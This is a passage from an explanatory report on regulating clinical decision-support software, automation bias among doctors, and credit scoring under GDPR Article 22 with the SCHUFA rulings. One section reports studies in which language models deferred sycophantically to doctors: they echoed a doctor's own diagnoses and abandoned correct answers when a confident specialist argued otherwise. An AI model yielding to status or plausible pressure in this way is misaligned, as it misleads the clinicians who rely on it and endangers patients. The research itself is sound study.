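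The law also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services return exempt decision support software to device regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the evidence, allow at least 30 days for comments, and consider, among other things, whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of a recommendation. This factor reflects real working conditions more closely than the maker's intention does. But it applies only to products that someone already has grounds to think dangerous, and the FDA receives less information about software it doesn't regulate.

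### Informing, driving, and treating or diagnosing

The FDA's guidance refers readers to a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The scheme, published in 2014, has three levels for how important the software's information is to the decision. Software informs clinical management if it sets out options or gathers information without prompting action soon. It drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by identifying early signs of a disease. It treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its information immediately or soon. That person may be a doctor, so software can "treat" in this sense without acting on its own.

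The scheme combines this role with the seriousness of the patient's condition to give four risk categories. Software that treats or diagnoses a critical condition falls in category IV, the highest. Software that only informs decisions about a critical condition falls in category II, as does software that treats or diagnoses a non-serious condition. The US exemption has no such gradations, and software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria.

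The regulators returned to the subject in IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). According to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, the document warns against using its considerations as a checklist and reminds makers to reassess their software's risk when it changes. An update may turn a tool that informs doctors into one that drives their decisions.

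### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a different reason to classify software. It publishes the codes with which US doctors report and bill for their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts AI into three classes by what the software produces:

- Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without calculating a new measure or drawing a conclusion.
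- Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, and leaves the doctor to interpret it.
- Autonomous software interprets the measure as well, and recommends a diagnosis or treatment or starts the treatment itself.

Autonomous software has three levels. At Level I, it makes a recommendation that a doctor must use her judgement to implement or reject. At Level II, it prepares to act but must give her a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for instance by sending an alert. At Level III, it acts and continues unless she intervenes. Under the older, plainer wording in the AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, a doctor must act for a Level I output to take effect and must take the initiative to contest a Level III output.

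The table shows where variants of an antibiotic tool would probably fall under the three schemes, if the patient is stable and the doctor can see the basis of each output.

| What the tool does | US exemption | IMDRF | AMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays allergies and past test results | Exempt | Informs | Assistive |
| Estimates a 6% risk of a resistant organism | Device, rules not enforced if a single score is appropriate | Informs or drives | Augmentative |
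| Recommends one drug | Device, rules not enforced if no other drug is appropriate | Drives | Autonomous, Level I |
| Orders the drug in an hour unless the doctor cancels | Device | Treats | Autonomous, Level II |

The AMA would thus call a tool "autonomous" even though the FDA may leave it unregulated as support for a doctor's judgement. The AMA classifies software by how much of the intellectual work it has done, and software that names a drug has done nearly all of it. The FDA considers whether the doctor can still do that work herself. A hospital therefore cannot infer from "autonomous" in a billing code that the software acts alone, or from "decision support" on a product that the doctor does the thinking.

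The boundaries between the AMA's classes are also unclear. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that applicants for new codes had particular trouble distinguishing assistive from augmentative software. The panel has accepted 43 codes that use the classes, compared with one AI code when it first considered the scheme in 2021.

### Software that acts alone

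Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group behind the AMA's classes, told the AMA that autonomous devices would still be "under the judgment of the prudent physician" treating the individual patient. That is true at Level I. At Level II it depends on whether the doctor sees the alert in time and can easily respond. Her position is much like that of the loan officer whose bank issues every decision at five o'clock unless she objects. At Level III, the AMA expects a doctor to oversee the software's performance, typically across many of its actions, to see whether treatment is meeting its goals. She judges the results of a policy and may never consider a particular dose. Automated insulin pumps work roughly this way. They adjust the flow every few minutes in response to a glucose sensor, too often for anyone to approve each change, and a patient would gain little from such approval.

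Doctors have traditionally authorised each prescription renewal. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews common prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The system asks the patient the questions a doctor would ask, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Under the announced plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can issue renewals without a doctor approving each one.

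A doctor originally chose the drug, but renewing it requires a new judgement that nothing has changed enough to make it unsuitable. The software makes that judgement, so its use is decisional for every patient whose case it does not pass to a doctor. The FDA's exemption for decision support could not cover such a renewal, because the exemption applies only if a professional receives the recommendation and can review it. Utah's permission does not settle whether federal device rules apply.

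Doctors review the system's first 250 renewals before it works alone, which is more than the review criterion requires for exempt software. But this check could miss rare mistakes. Even if doctors found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often doctors make the same mistakes when they renew prescriptions in a few seconds at the end of the day.

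## What clinicians do with AI recommendations

The US exemption for decision support relies on clinicians to check what the software recommends. Researchers test whether clinicians do this by giving them some wrong advice and counting how often they reject it. The results depend heavily on the task and on how the software presents its advice, and few of the experiments involve real patients.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

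In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

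| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced readers rated nearly half the images correctly, compared with one in five for the least experienced. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was, an error that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

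The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI system. They made 30% of them wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that nobody read the images without suggestions. Some radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 images anyway, so the drop in accuracy isn't an exact measure of the suggestions' influence.

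Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a smaller study that did compare readers' performance with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. Among the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% without AI prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when they had the AI. The AI had given them no recommendation to override, but they seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

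Doctors may do better with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. That is a serious rate of harm, but clinicians rejected three-quarters of the errors. A doctor who is with the patient can check the reading by looking at the trace and taking a pulse.

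### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, which might make errors harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the doctors received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

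Doctors with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received the flawed set. The two groups' overall diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, the second group got about 62% of those right. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Assuming that the rest did as well as the first group, the doctors who saw the wrong advice still diagnosed about half of the flawed cases correctly. They were weighing the advice to some extent, but not well enough to protect their patients.

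Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. He also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, but some were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty judging advice.

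Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which some of 50 doctors had access to GPT-4 for a set of difficult cases. According to Sánchez, the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with ordinary reference tools, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

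Doctors followed bad advice in one trial and failed to use good advice in another. Both would happen if doctors often can't tell good advice from bad, and accept or reject a suggestion for some other reason, such as how well it fits what they already suspect.

### Whether explanations help

Better explanations might help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in. The mistakes differed between formats.

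| Format | Model's first answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked, with brief reasons | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. In their data, radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong answers more often than those who saw the list of five, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Some of the reasoning format's advantage probably came from the model being right more often when it gave its reasoning. An analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning, but the format made no significant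 difference in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. That comparison excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most.

The poor result for the list is awkward for regulators, because the FDA's criteria favour a ranked list over a single answer and doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five options assume the list is complete and stop looking for others. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The model's first answer was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with the reasoning, and the seven errors may have been more convincing.

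An explanation is probably most useful when it makes an AI's recommendation easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A radiologist can quickly look at the part of a scan that an explanation mentions. But a doctor who reads three paragraphs on why a patient has a rare immune disease may have to redo most of the diagnosis to find any flaw.

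### A copilot during the consultation

In a consultation, the doctor has to decide what to ask, whereas a written case gives her all the facts at once. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a copilot that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses, questions and examinations during the consultation. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, most of whom were hard to diagnose. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. After statistical adjustment, these included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it.

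The copilot also generated suggestions that were hidden from doctors, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistakes unprompted. When the copilot's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations when the suggestion was visible and 38.8% when it was hidden. Without the hidden suggestions, the researchers might have attributed all 55.8% to the copilot. There were too few consultations to rule out chance as the explanation for the 17-point difference.

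In the published counts, when the copilot's suggestion was correct, doctors' first diagnoses matched it in 82% of consultations if they could see it and 64% if they could not, a rise of 18 percentage points. Seeing a suggestion thus seems to have influenced doctors about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Doctors still did better overall with the copilot, because it was right nearly twice as often as it was wrong.

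Consultations took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the copilot. The copilot helped most in the hardest quarter of cases and seemed to make doctors slightly worse in the easiest quarter. But the researchers classified cases as easy if doctors without the copilot had done well on them, so some may have been labelled easy only because those doctors were lucky. Pinilla works for the company that makes the copilot. The researchers describe the study as a stress test and make no claim about everyday practice.

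### A hospital trial that found no change

A much larger trial with real patients seems to contradict these results. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report that gave a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists read each report just before the patient came in.

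Tao and colleagues then looked for signs that the specialists had copied the chatbot's conclusions. They trained a classifier to tell the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who had not, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments. Yet the chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in two-thirds of cases, and in most of the others the specialist had recorded nothing to compare it with. As with the bail recommendations, much of this agreement would probably have occurred without the chatbot.

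This trial may have found no effect, unlike the experiments, partly because it measured the average change across all patients, and most of the chatbot's advice may have been unremarkable. The experiments measured what happens when the advice is wrong, but nobody planted errors in the chatbot's reports. If 5% of its diagnoses were wrong and specialists adopted half of those, they would have accepted a wrong diagnosis for about 17 of the 691 patients who used it without staff help. A comparison of whole sets of notes would be unlikely to detect that, though it would matter a great deal to those patients.

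Unlike the participants in most experiments, the specialists could also question and examine the patient. They spent about 15 seconds on each report, which might have been too little time for the report to shape their thinking, or enough to anchor their judgment.

Other findings suggest that the chatbot influenced the specialists. Consultations were 28.7% shorter, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. Of the 72 specialists who called the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Tao and colleagues take the unchanged notes as compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The trial makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it can't show whether specialists would have caught a wrong diagnosis, as they would need to for the use to be advisory.

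### When the model adopts the doctor's view

Doctors can also influence the software. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, describes a trial with 70 US doctors that used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently and then compare its conclusions with the doctor's. Some doctors saw the model's analysis first. Others wrote their own answers and pasted them in with the case, and the model was supposed to disregard those answers at first.

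The model often failed to give an independent opinion when it had seen the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, and in 3% when it had not. A doctor who shares her diagnoses before asking for a second opinion may therefore get her own opinion back and become more confident for no good reason. This also makes the tool's influence on doctors harder to measure, because a high agreement rate could mean that the tool is following the doctor.

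In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how often three language models switched to a clinician's answer on 308 medical exam questions. They told each model that a clinician had chosen a particular answer and varied only who the clinician was. When it would otherwise have answered differently, GPT-4o switched to the clinician's answer 2.0% of the time for a medical student and 12.8% for a specialist, compared with 3.5% and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Adding a claim that the doctor had been right in all nine previous cases, which the models never saw, raised the rate to 18.8% for GPT-4o and 16.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

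Reasons had a larger effect. When a clinician disputed the models' answers with a plausible argument invented to support a wrong one, the models abandoned about 30% of their correct answers. They also responded to sound arguments. GPT-4o corrected 58% of its mistakes when a medical student gave it valid reasoning, and nearly 90% when a specialist did. It is desirable for models to yield sometimes, because one that never changed its answer would be useless in discussion. But these models are most likely to give way to a confident senior doctor with a plausible but mistaken theory, and such a doctor most needs a second opinion.

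A hospital can reduce this problem fairly easily by having its software send the model only the facts of the case, without the doctor's diagnosis or rank, and save the model's answer before any discussion starts. The doctor could still argue with the model afterwards, but the original disagreement would stay on the record.

### What it costs to keep advice advisory

Designers have tried several ways to make doctors think before they accept an output. The simplest is to have the doctor commit to a judgment first. *AI Watchdog* reports that such interruptions, called cognitive forcing, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three versions failed in a study where 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

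Everett and colleagues' trial suggests how much accuracy and time doctors may lose by judging a case before they see the AI's analysis. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they judged first and then saw the analysis, and 85% if they saw the analysis first. The 3-point gap could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect the patient, doctors who judged first scored 8.9 points lower than those who saw the analysis first. They also took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, which could be chance too, or 92 seconds longer once the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. Over 20 patients, that adds 19 to 31 minutes.

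Judging first might have lowered accuracy less if the software had kept the doctors' answers from the model. Only the doctors who judged first gave the model their answers, and a model that repeats a doctor's ideas back to her has less to add. Judging first could also make patients more comfortable. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, members of the public thought less of a doctor's decision when she had used AI diagnoses than when she had used AI analyses or images, unless she had first assessed the patient herself.

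Another approach is to offer options, or evidence for and against them, and leave the choice to the doctor. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gives the rationale. If the model may be wrong, several pieces of information are more likely to include something accurate than one recommendation is, and the doctor has more room to make her own assessment. But this depends on her choosing well. In the paper's experiment, the 228 physicians picked the best treatment for complex cases only 47.1% of the time when they had no AI.

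*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* studied software that offers clinicians pieces of reasoning. They welcomed new information in complicated cases, but where guidelines already settled the matter, they wanted the AI only to confirm what they were doing. Such confirmation will rarely change a decision, but it could make a doctor overconfident if the guideline doesn't suit the patient.

A third design warns the doctor when advice looks doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

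The traffic light takes little effort to use, so it is practical in a busy clinic, but it is also one more output for the doctor to rely on. If she reads the advice carefully only when the light is red, the three models determine which cases receive her judgement. The models may also catch planted errors more easily than the mistakes that language models naturally share, and the light could stay green for those shared mistakes.

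Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can also help, though it could backfire if doctors expect blame mainly for disagreeing with the software.

### When following is simply correct

All these designs assume that hospitals should want doctors to resist AI recommendations more often, but that depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time with good suggestions and 20% with bad ones. Because 30% of the suggestions were wrong, they averaged about 62% overall. If only 5% had been wrong and the readers had behaved the same way, they would have averaged about 77%. If they would score 70% without the tool, its suggestions would help them as long as fewer than about one in six was wrong, even if they got no better at spotting errors.

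Large trials show that AI support can improve screening. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which more than 100,000 women had their mammograms read either by two readers, as usual, or with AI support. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and reduced the reading workload by 44%. More missed cases would lead to more cancers surfacing between screenings, but these were no more common with AI support. In a trial of colonoscopy, software that marks suspicious tissue raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In both settings, a doctor can check the AI's mark by looking at the marked spot.

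Doctors have no such quick check when diagnosing from a complicated history, and there the case for following the AI is more uncomfortable. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those it advised. Everett and colleagues found that doctors with AI did no better than the AI by itself. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together. These experiments used written cases and models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which strengthens the case for following them but also gives doctors less practice at catching the mistakes that remain.

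When an AI system gives no reasons for its recommendations, a doctor can't rely on her sense that one looks strange. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that improves on current treatment must sometimes recommend what the medical team would not have done, so its best and worst advice may look equally odd. The doctor loses the benefit of the system if she rejects every unusual recommendation, but she will eventually harm someone if she accepts them all. Experience may not teach her to tell good advice from bad, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

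Following a tool can also weaken the skill a doctor needs to check it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The two groups of patients may have differed, and three months is a short time, so the drop is only an early warning of possible lasting harm.

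The hospital should mostly decide whether doctors follow a tool, because it can compare the tool's output with what happened to thousands of patients. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who saw the alerts one patient at a time had little chance of discovering these error rates.

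## When a credit score amounts to a credit decision

Lenders choose in advance which applications a person will see, so a score from the same system can be advice on one application and the decision on the next. If a bank refuses an applicant before any employee has opened the file, nobody can notice what the score left out. A doctor who gets bad advice from software, by contrast, usually has the patient in front of her and may notice the error.

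### From score to outcome

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and buys a score for each applicant from a credit agency. Its computer refuses the 300 applicants who score below 600 and approves the 550 who score above 640. The other 150 fall into a referral band, where a loan officer reads each file, and she refuses 90. Some of the low scorers complain, and a manager reopens four of their files and approves the loans. An officer considered only 90, or 23%, of the 386 people the bank ended up refusing.

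For the low scorers this use of the score is decisional, even though the bank's managers are free to make exceptions. In the referral band it may be advisory, depending on what the officer does with the score. If she treats 605 as a refusal unless something in the file stands out, the score may decide most of those cases too. The bank can also change how much the score decides without changing the software. A band from 580 to 660, for example, would send more applicants to a person, who would then have less time for each.

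Neither the credit agency nor the bank can fully explain a refusal, because the agency doesn't know the bank's cut-off and the bank doesn't know the agency's formula. European law on credit scoring has developed largely in response to this split in knowledge.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". This right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

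Even if a lender tries to avoid all this by having an employee approve each refusal, no employee is involved in the earlier step of calculating the score. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to choose which of these steps to examine.

*OQ v Land Hessen*, which the CJEU decided in 2023, began when a lender refused OQ a loan and OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the rest as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22.

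The CJEU checked three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers calculate the scores, so this condition caused no difficulty.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. Here the judges relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden court, that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

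The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation and the bank generally wouldn't have one to give.

The CJEU examined the calculation of the score, so it could apply "solely" to a step in which no person takes part. The loan officer matters only to the third condition, which concerns how strongly the bank relies on the score. Even if she signed every refusal, that would not stop the score from being a solely automated decision by the agency. The bank could still argue that her involvement kept its own refusal from being solely automated.

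The phrase "in almost all cases" gives only an agreement rate, but the Wiesbaden court had better evidence than that. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports the court's observation that a poor score almost always led to refusal, even where the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. This comes closer to showing that the score influenced the decision, because strengths elsewhere in the application did not prevent refusal. The CJEU took the finding as given and left national courts to establish how much the score mattered in each case.

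### One score, different uses

Lawyers quickly objected that an agency does not control what lenders do with its scores. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing write that agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. They therefore think the judgment rests on a questionable premise. They also stress that a score would fall outside Article 22 if lenders treat it as one factor among several.

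The contracts are weak evidence of practice, because a lender can agree to consider other factors and still program its computer to refuse everyone below 600. An agency could require customers to tell it how they use the score, and could charge more to those who won't or refuse to supply them. But it would still have trouble finding out how a busy loan officer treats a score of 605.

Genicot raises a related problem in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score may be a decision if the bank that receives it applies a strict cut-off, but only information if the bank weighs it against everything else. The GDPR requires the credit agency to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point the agency can't know which kind of bank will buy the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may use it too. One solution he considers is to treat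 every credit score as a decision.

Treating every credit score as a decision would work well for explanations, which an agency can give to everyone at modest cost. But it would drastically limit when the agency may calculate scores at all, because Article 22 prohibits automated decisions that fit none of its exceptions. The agency would need legal authority or consent even to supply a bank that gave the score little weight. The law applies the same test to the right to an explanation and to the prohibition, but there is a reasonable case for granting the right however the score is used and applying the prohibition only to scores that settle outcomes.

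### What a refused applicant has to prove

After the CJEU's judgment, German courts disagreed about how a claimant could show that a score was decisive.

| Court | What the claimant had to show |
|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, 2024 | An abstract risk that the score determines contracts |
| Bayreuth Regional Court, 2025 | Actual refusals, together with SCHUFA's central role in the credit market, unless SCHUFA could rebut the presumption |
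| Munich and Nuremberg Higher Regional Courts, 2025 | Specific proof that this particular decision depended on the score |
| Federal Court of Justice, 2026 | A score sent to a company and an adverse decision around the same time, unless the agency could rebut the presumption |

PayTechLaw reports that the Bayreuth court awarded the claimant €3,000. The judges thought it highly unusual, in automated mass-market business, for someone with a poor SCHUFA score to be accepted. A court in Bamberg awarded €1,000 and held that a score could be decisive without being the only reason.

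The higher regional courts were stricter because the CJEU had created no general presumption and lending law requires banks to consider factors such as income and assets. In OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the court refused an injunction to a claimant who had not shown that a decision rested mainly on the score. Another German ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), held that a score's possible influence on a decision was not enough. This was a defensible reading of the CJEU's words, but in practice it required claimants to prove what had happened inside a bank whose procedures they could not see.

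Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, rejected the stricter standard on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. In 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a table of all the scores about him that it had given its customers in the previous twelve months. The estimates it had given a single bank of his probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. He sued for an explanation, and the higher regional court in Dresden partly agreed with him.

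The federal judges overturned that judgment because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed him. They held that a person is significantly affected only if someone else relies mainly on the score in deciding about a contract. But they also made this much easier to prove: if an agency sent a score to a company and the company made an adverse decision at around the same time, a court will presume that the decision rested mainly on the score. The agency then has to cast doubt on that presumption. The judges expressly departed from the standards of six higher courts. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Dresden court must now rehear four cases.

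SCHUFA also argued that banking law obliges lenders to assess creditworthiness themselves. The judges replied that this duty does not show how much weight lenders give the score in practice. The same answer applies to the contracts that Boardman and Lölfing describe.

A presumption based on timing will sometimes be wrong, since a bank may refuse someone for low income on the day it receives a poor score. But the agency can ask the bank, its customer, for evidence far more easily than the applicant can. If the refusal was automated, the evidence may be simple to produce, because the bank can run the application through its rule again with a better score and nothing else changed. Another refusal would show that the score did not decide the case, while an approval would make it hard for the agency to argue that it only gave advice.

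### What the agency must explain

An applicant who has established that the score was a decision still needs a useful explanation of it. In February 2025, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the CJEU ruled that the person must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and how. The judges suggested that an agency might explain this by showing how much different data would have changed the result. It doesn't have to provide a complex formula or describe every step in the calculation. The CJEU also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to a court or authority, which weighs the competing interests.

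The German federal judges applied these principles to SCHUFA's 2023 letter. According to Pfitzer, they found that if the scores were automated decisions, listing types of data with ratings from "++" to "–" would not be enough. SCHUFA would also have to explain how it arrived at the ratings, how it weighted the types of data against each other, and why scores for the same bank differed so much. It would not have to explain how scientifically sound the scoring model was, because the judges found that the GDPR's right to information does not cover this.

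Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption, which she compares to inferring lightning from thunder. But she objects that people gain the right to a detailed explanation only after they have been disadvantaged, so the right limits damage instead of giving them control over their data. Applicants might find a mistaken entry in time if they could see its effect before applying. However, the GDPR lets people request the underlying data even if they haven't been refused credit, and the ruling withholds only the explanation of how the agency uses the data.

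SCHUFA now gives much of that explanation voluntarily. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas) describes the model SCHUFA introduced in March 2026, which uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data. Consumers can look up their points for each criterion in a free account. For example, someone with no record of missed payments gets 264 points for that criterion, while someone who has just settled a missed payment gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. All industries now receive the same score, whereas SCHUFA used to produce six different ones and show consumers a seventh that lenders didn't use. By March, about a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched to the new one, and the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028.

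A customer can therefore work out that a recently settled debt lowered her score by 164 points, but not whether a particular bank would have lent to her with those points, because that depends on the bank's cut-off. SCHUFA calculates no score for people with an unresolved missed payment. A bank that refuses everyone without a score would be letting the agency's records determine those cases too, and the applicant would have no points to examine. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, deals with complaints that the new scoring is still hard to follow.

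### When the lender may automate and the agency may not

Two data protection authorities applied the SCHUFA judgment in September 2025, and their decisions show how differently Article 22 can apply to the two companies involved in one refusal. In one case, described by the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, an Austrian consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later. The Austrian authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part. The supplier had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870 as a decisive criterion, so both companies had made automated decisions.

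The authority accepted that the supplier needed its automated check to enter into a contract, but reprimanded it for explaining the check poorly. KSV1870 could not use the same exception because it had no contract with the consumer. It also had neither legal authorisation nor consent, so the authority prohibited it from calculating scores about that person for automated decisions without their consent. The supplier could therefore lawfully automate the decision, but the agency could not lawfully supply the score it mainly relied on. This odd result follows from treating one refusal as two decisions with separate justifications.

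In the same month, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's computers had rejected credit card applications without human intervention, and when customers asked why, it replied with standard phrases. The company had plainly automated its own decisions, so the authority did not have to work out who had made them. For agencies, Austria's courts have continued to focus on the effect of the automated result. In June 2026, in a ruling published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), the Supreme Administrative Court again asked whether such a result had played a decisive role in a third party's decision.

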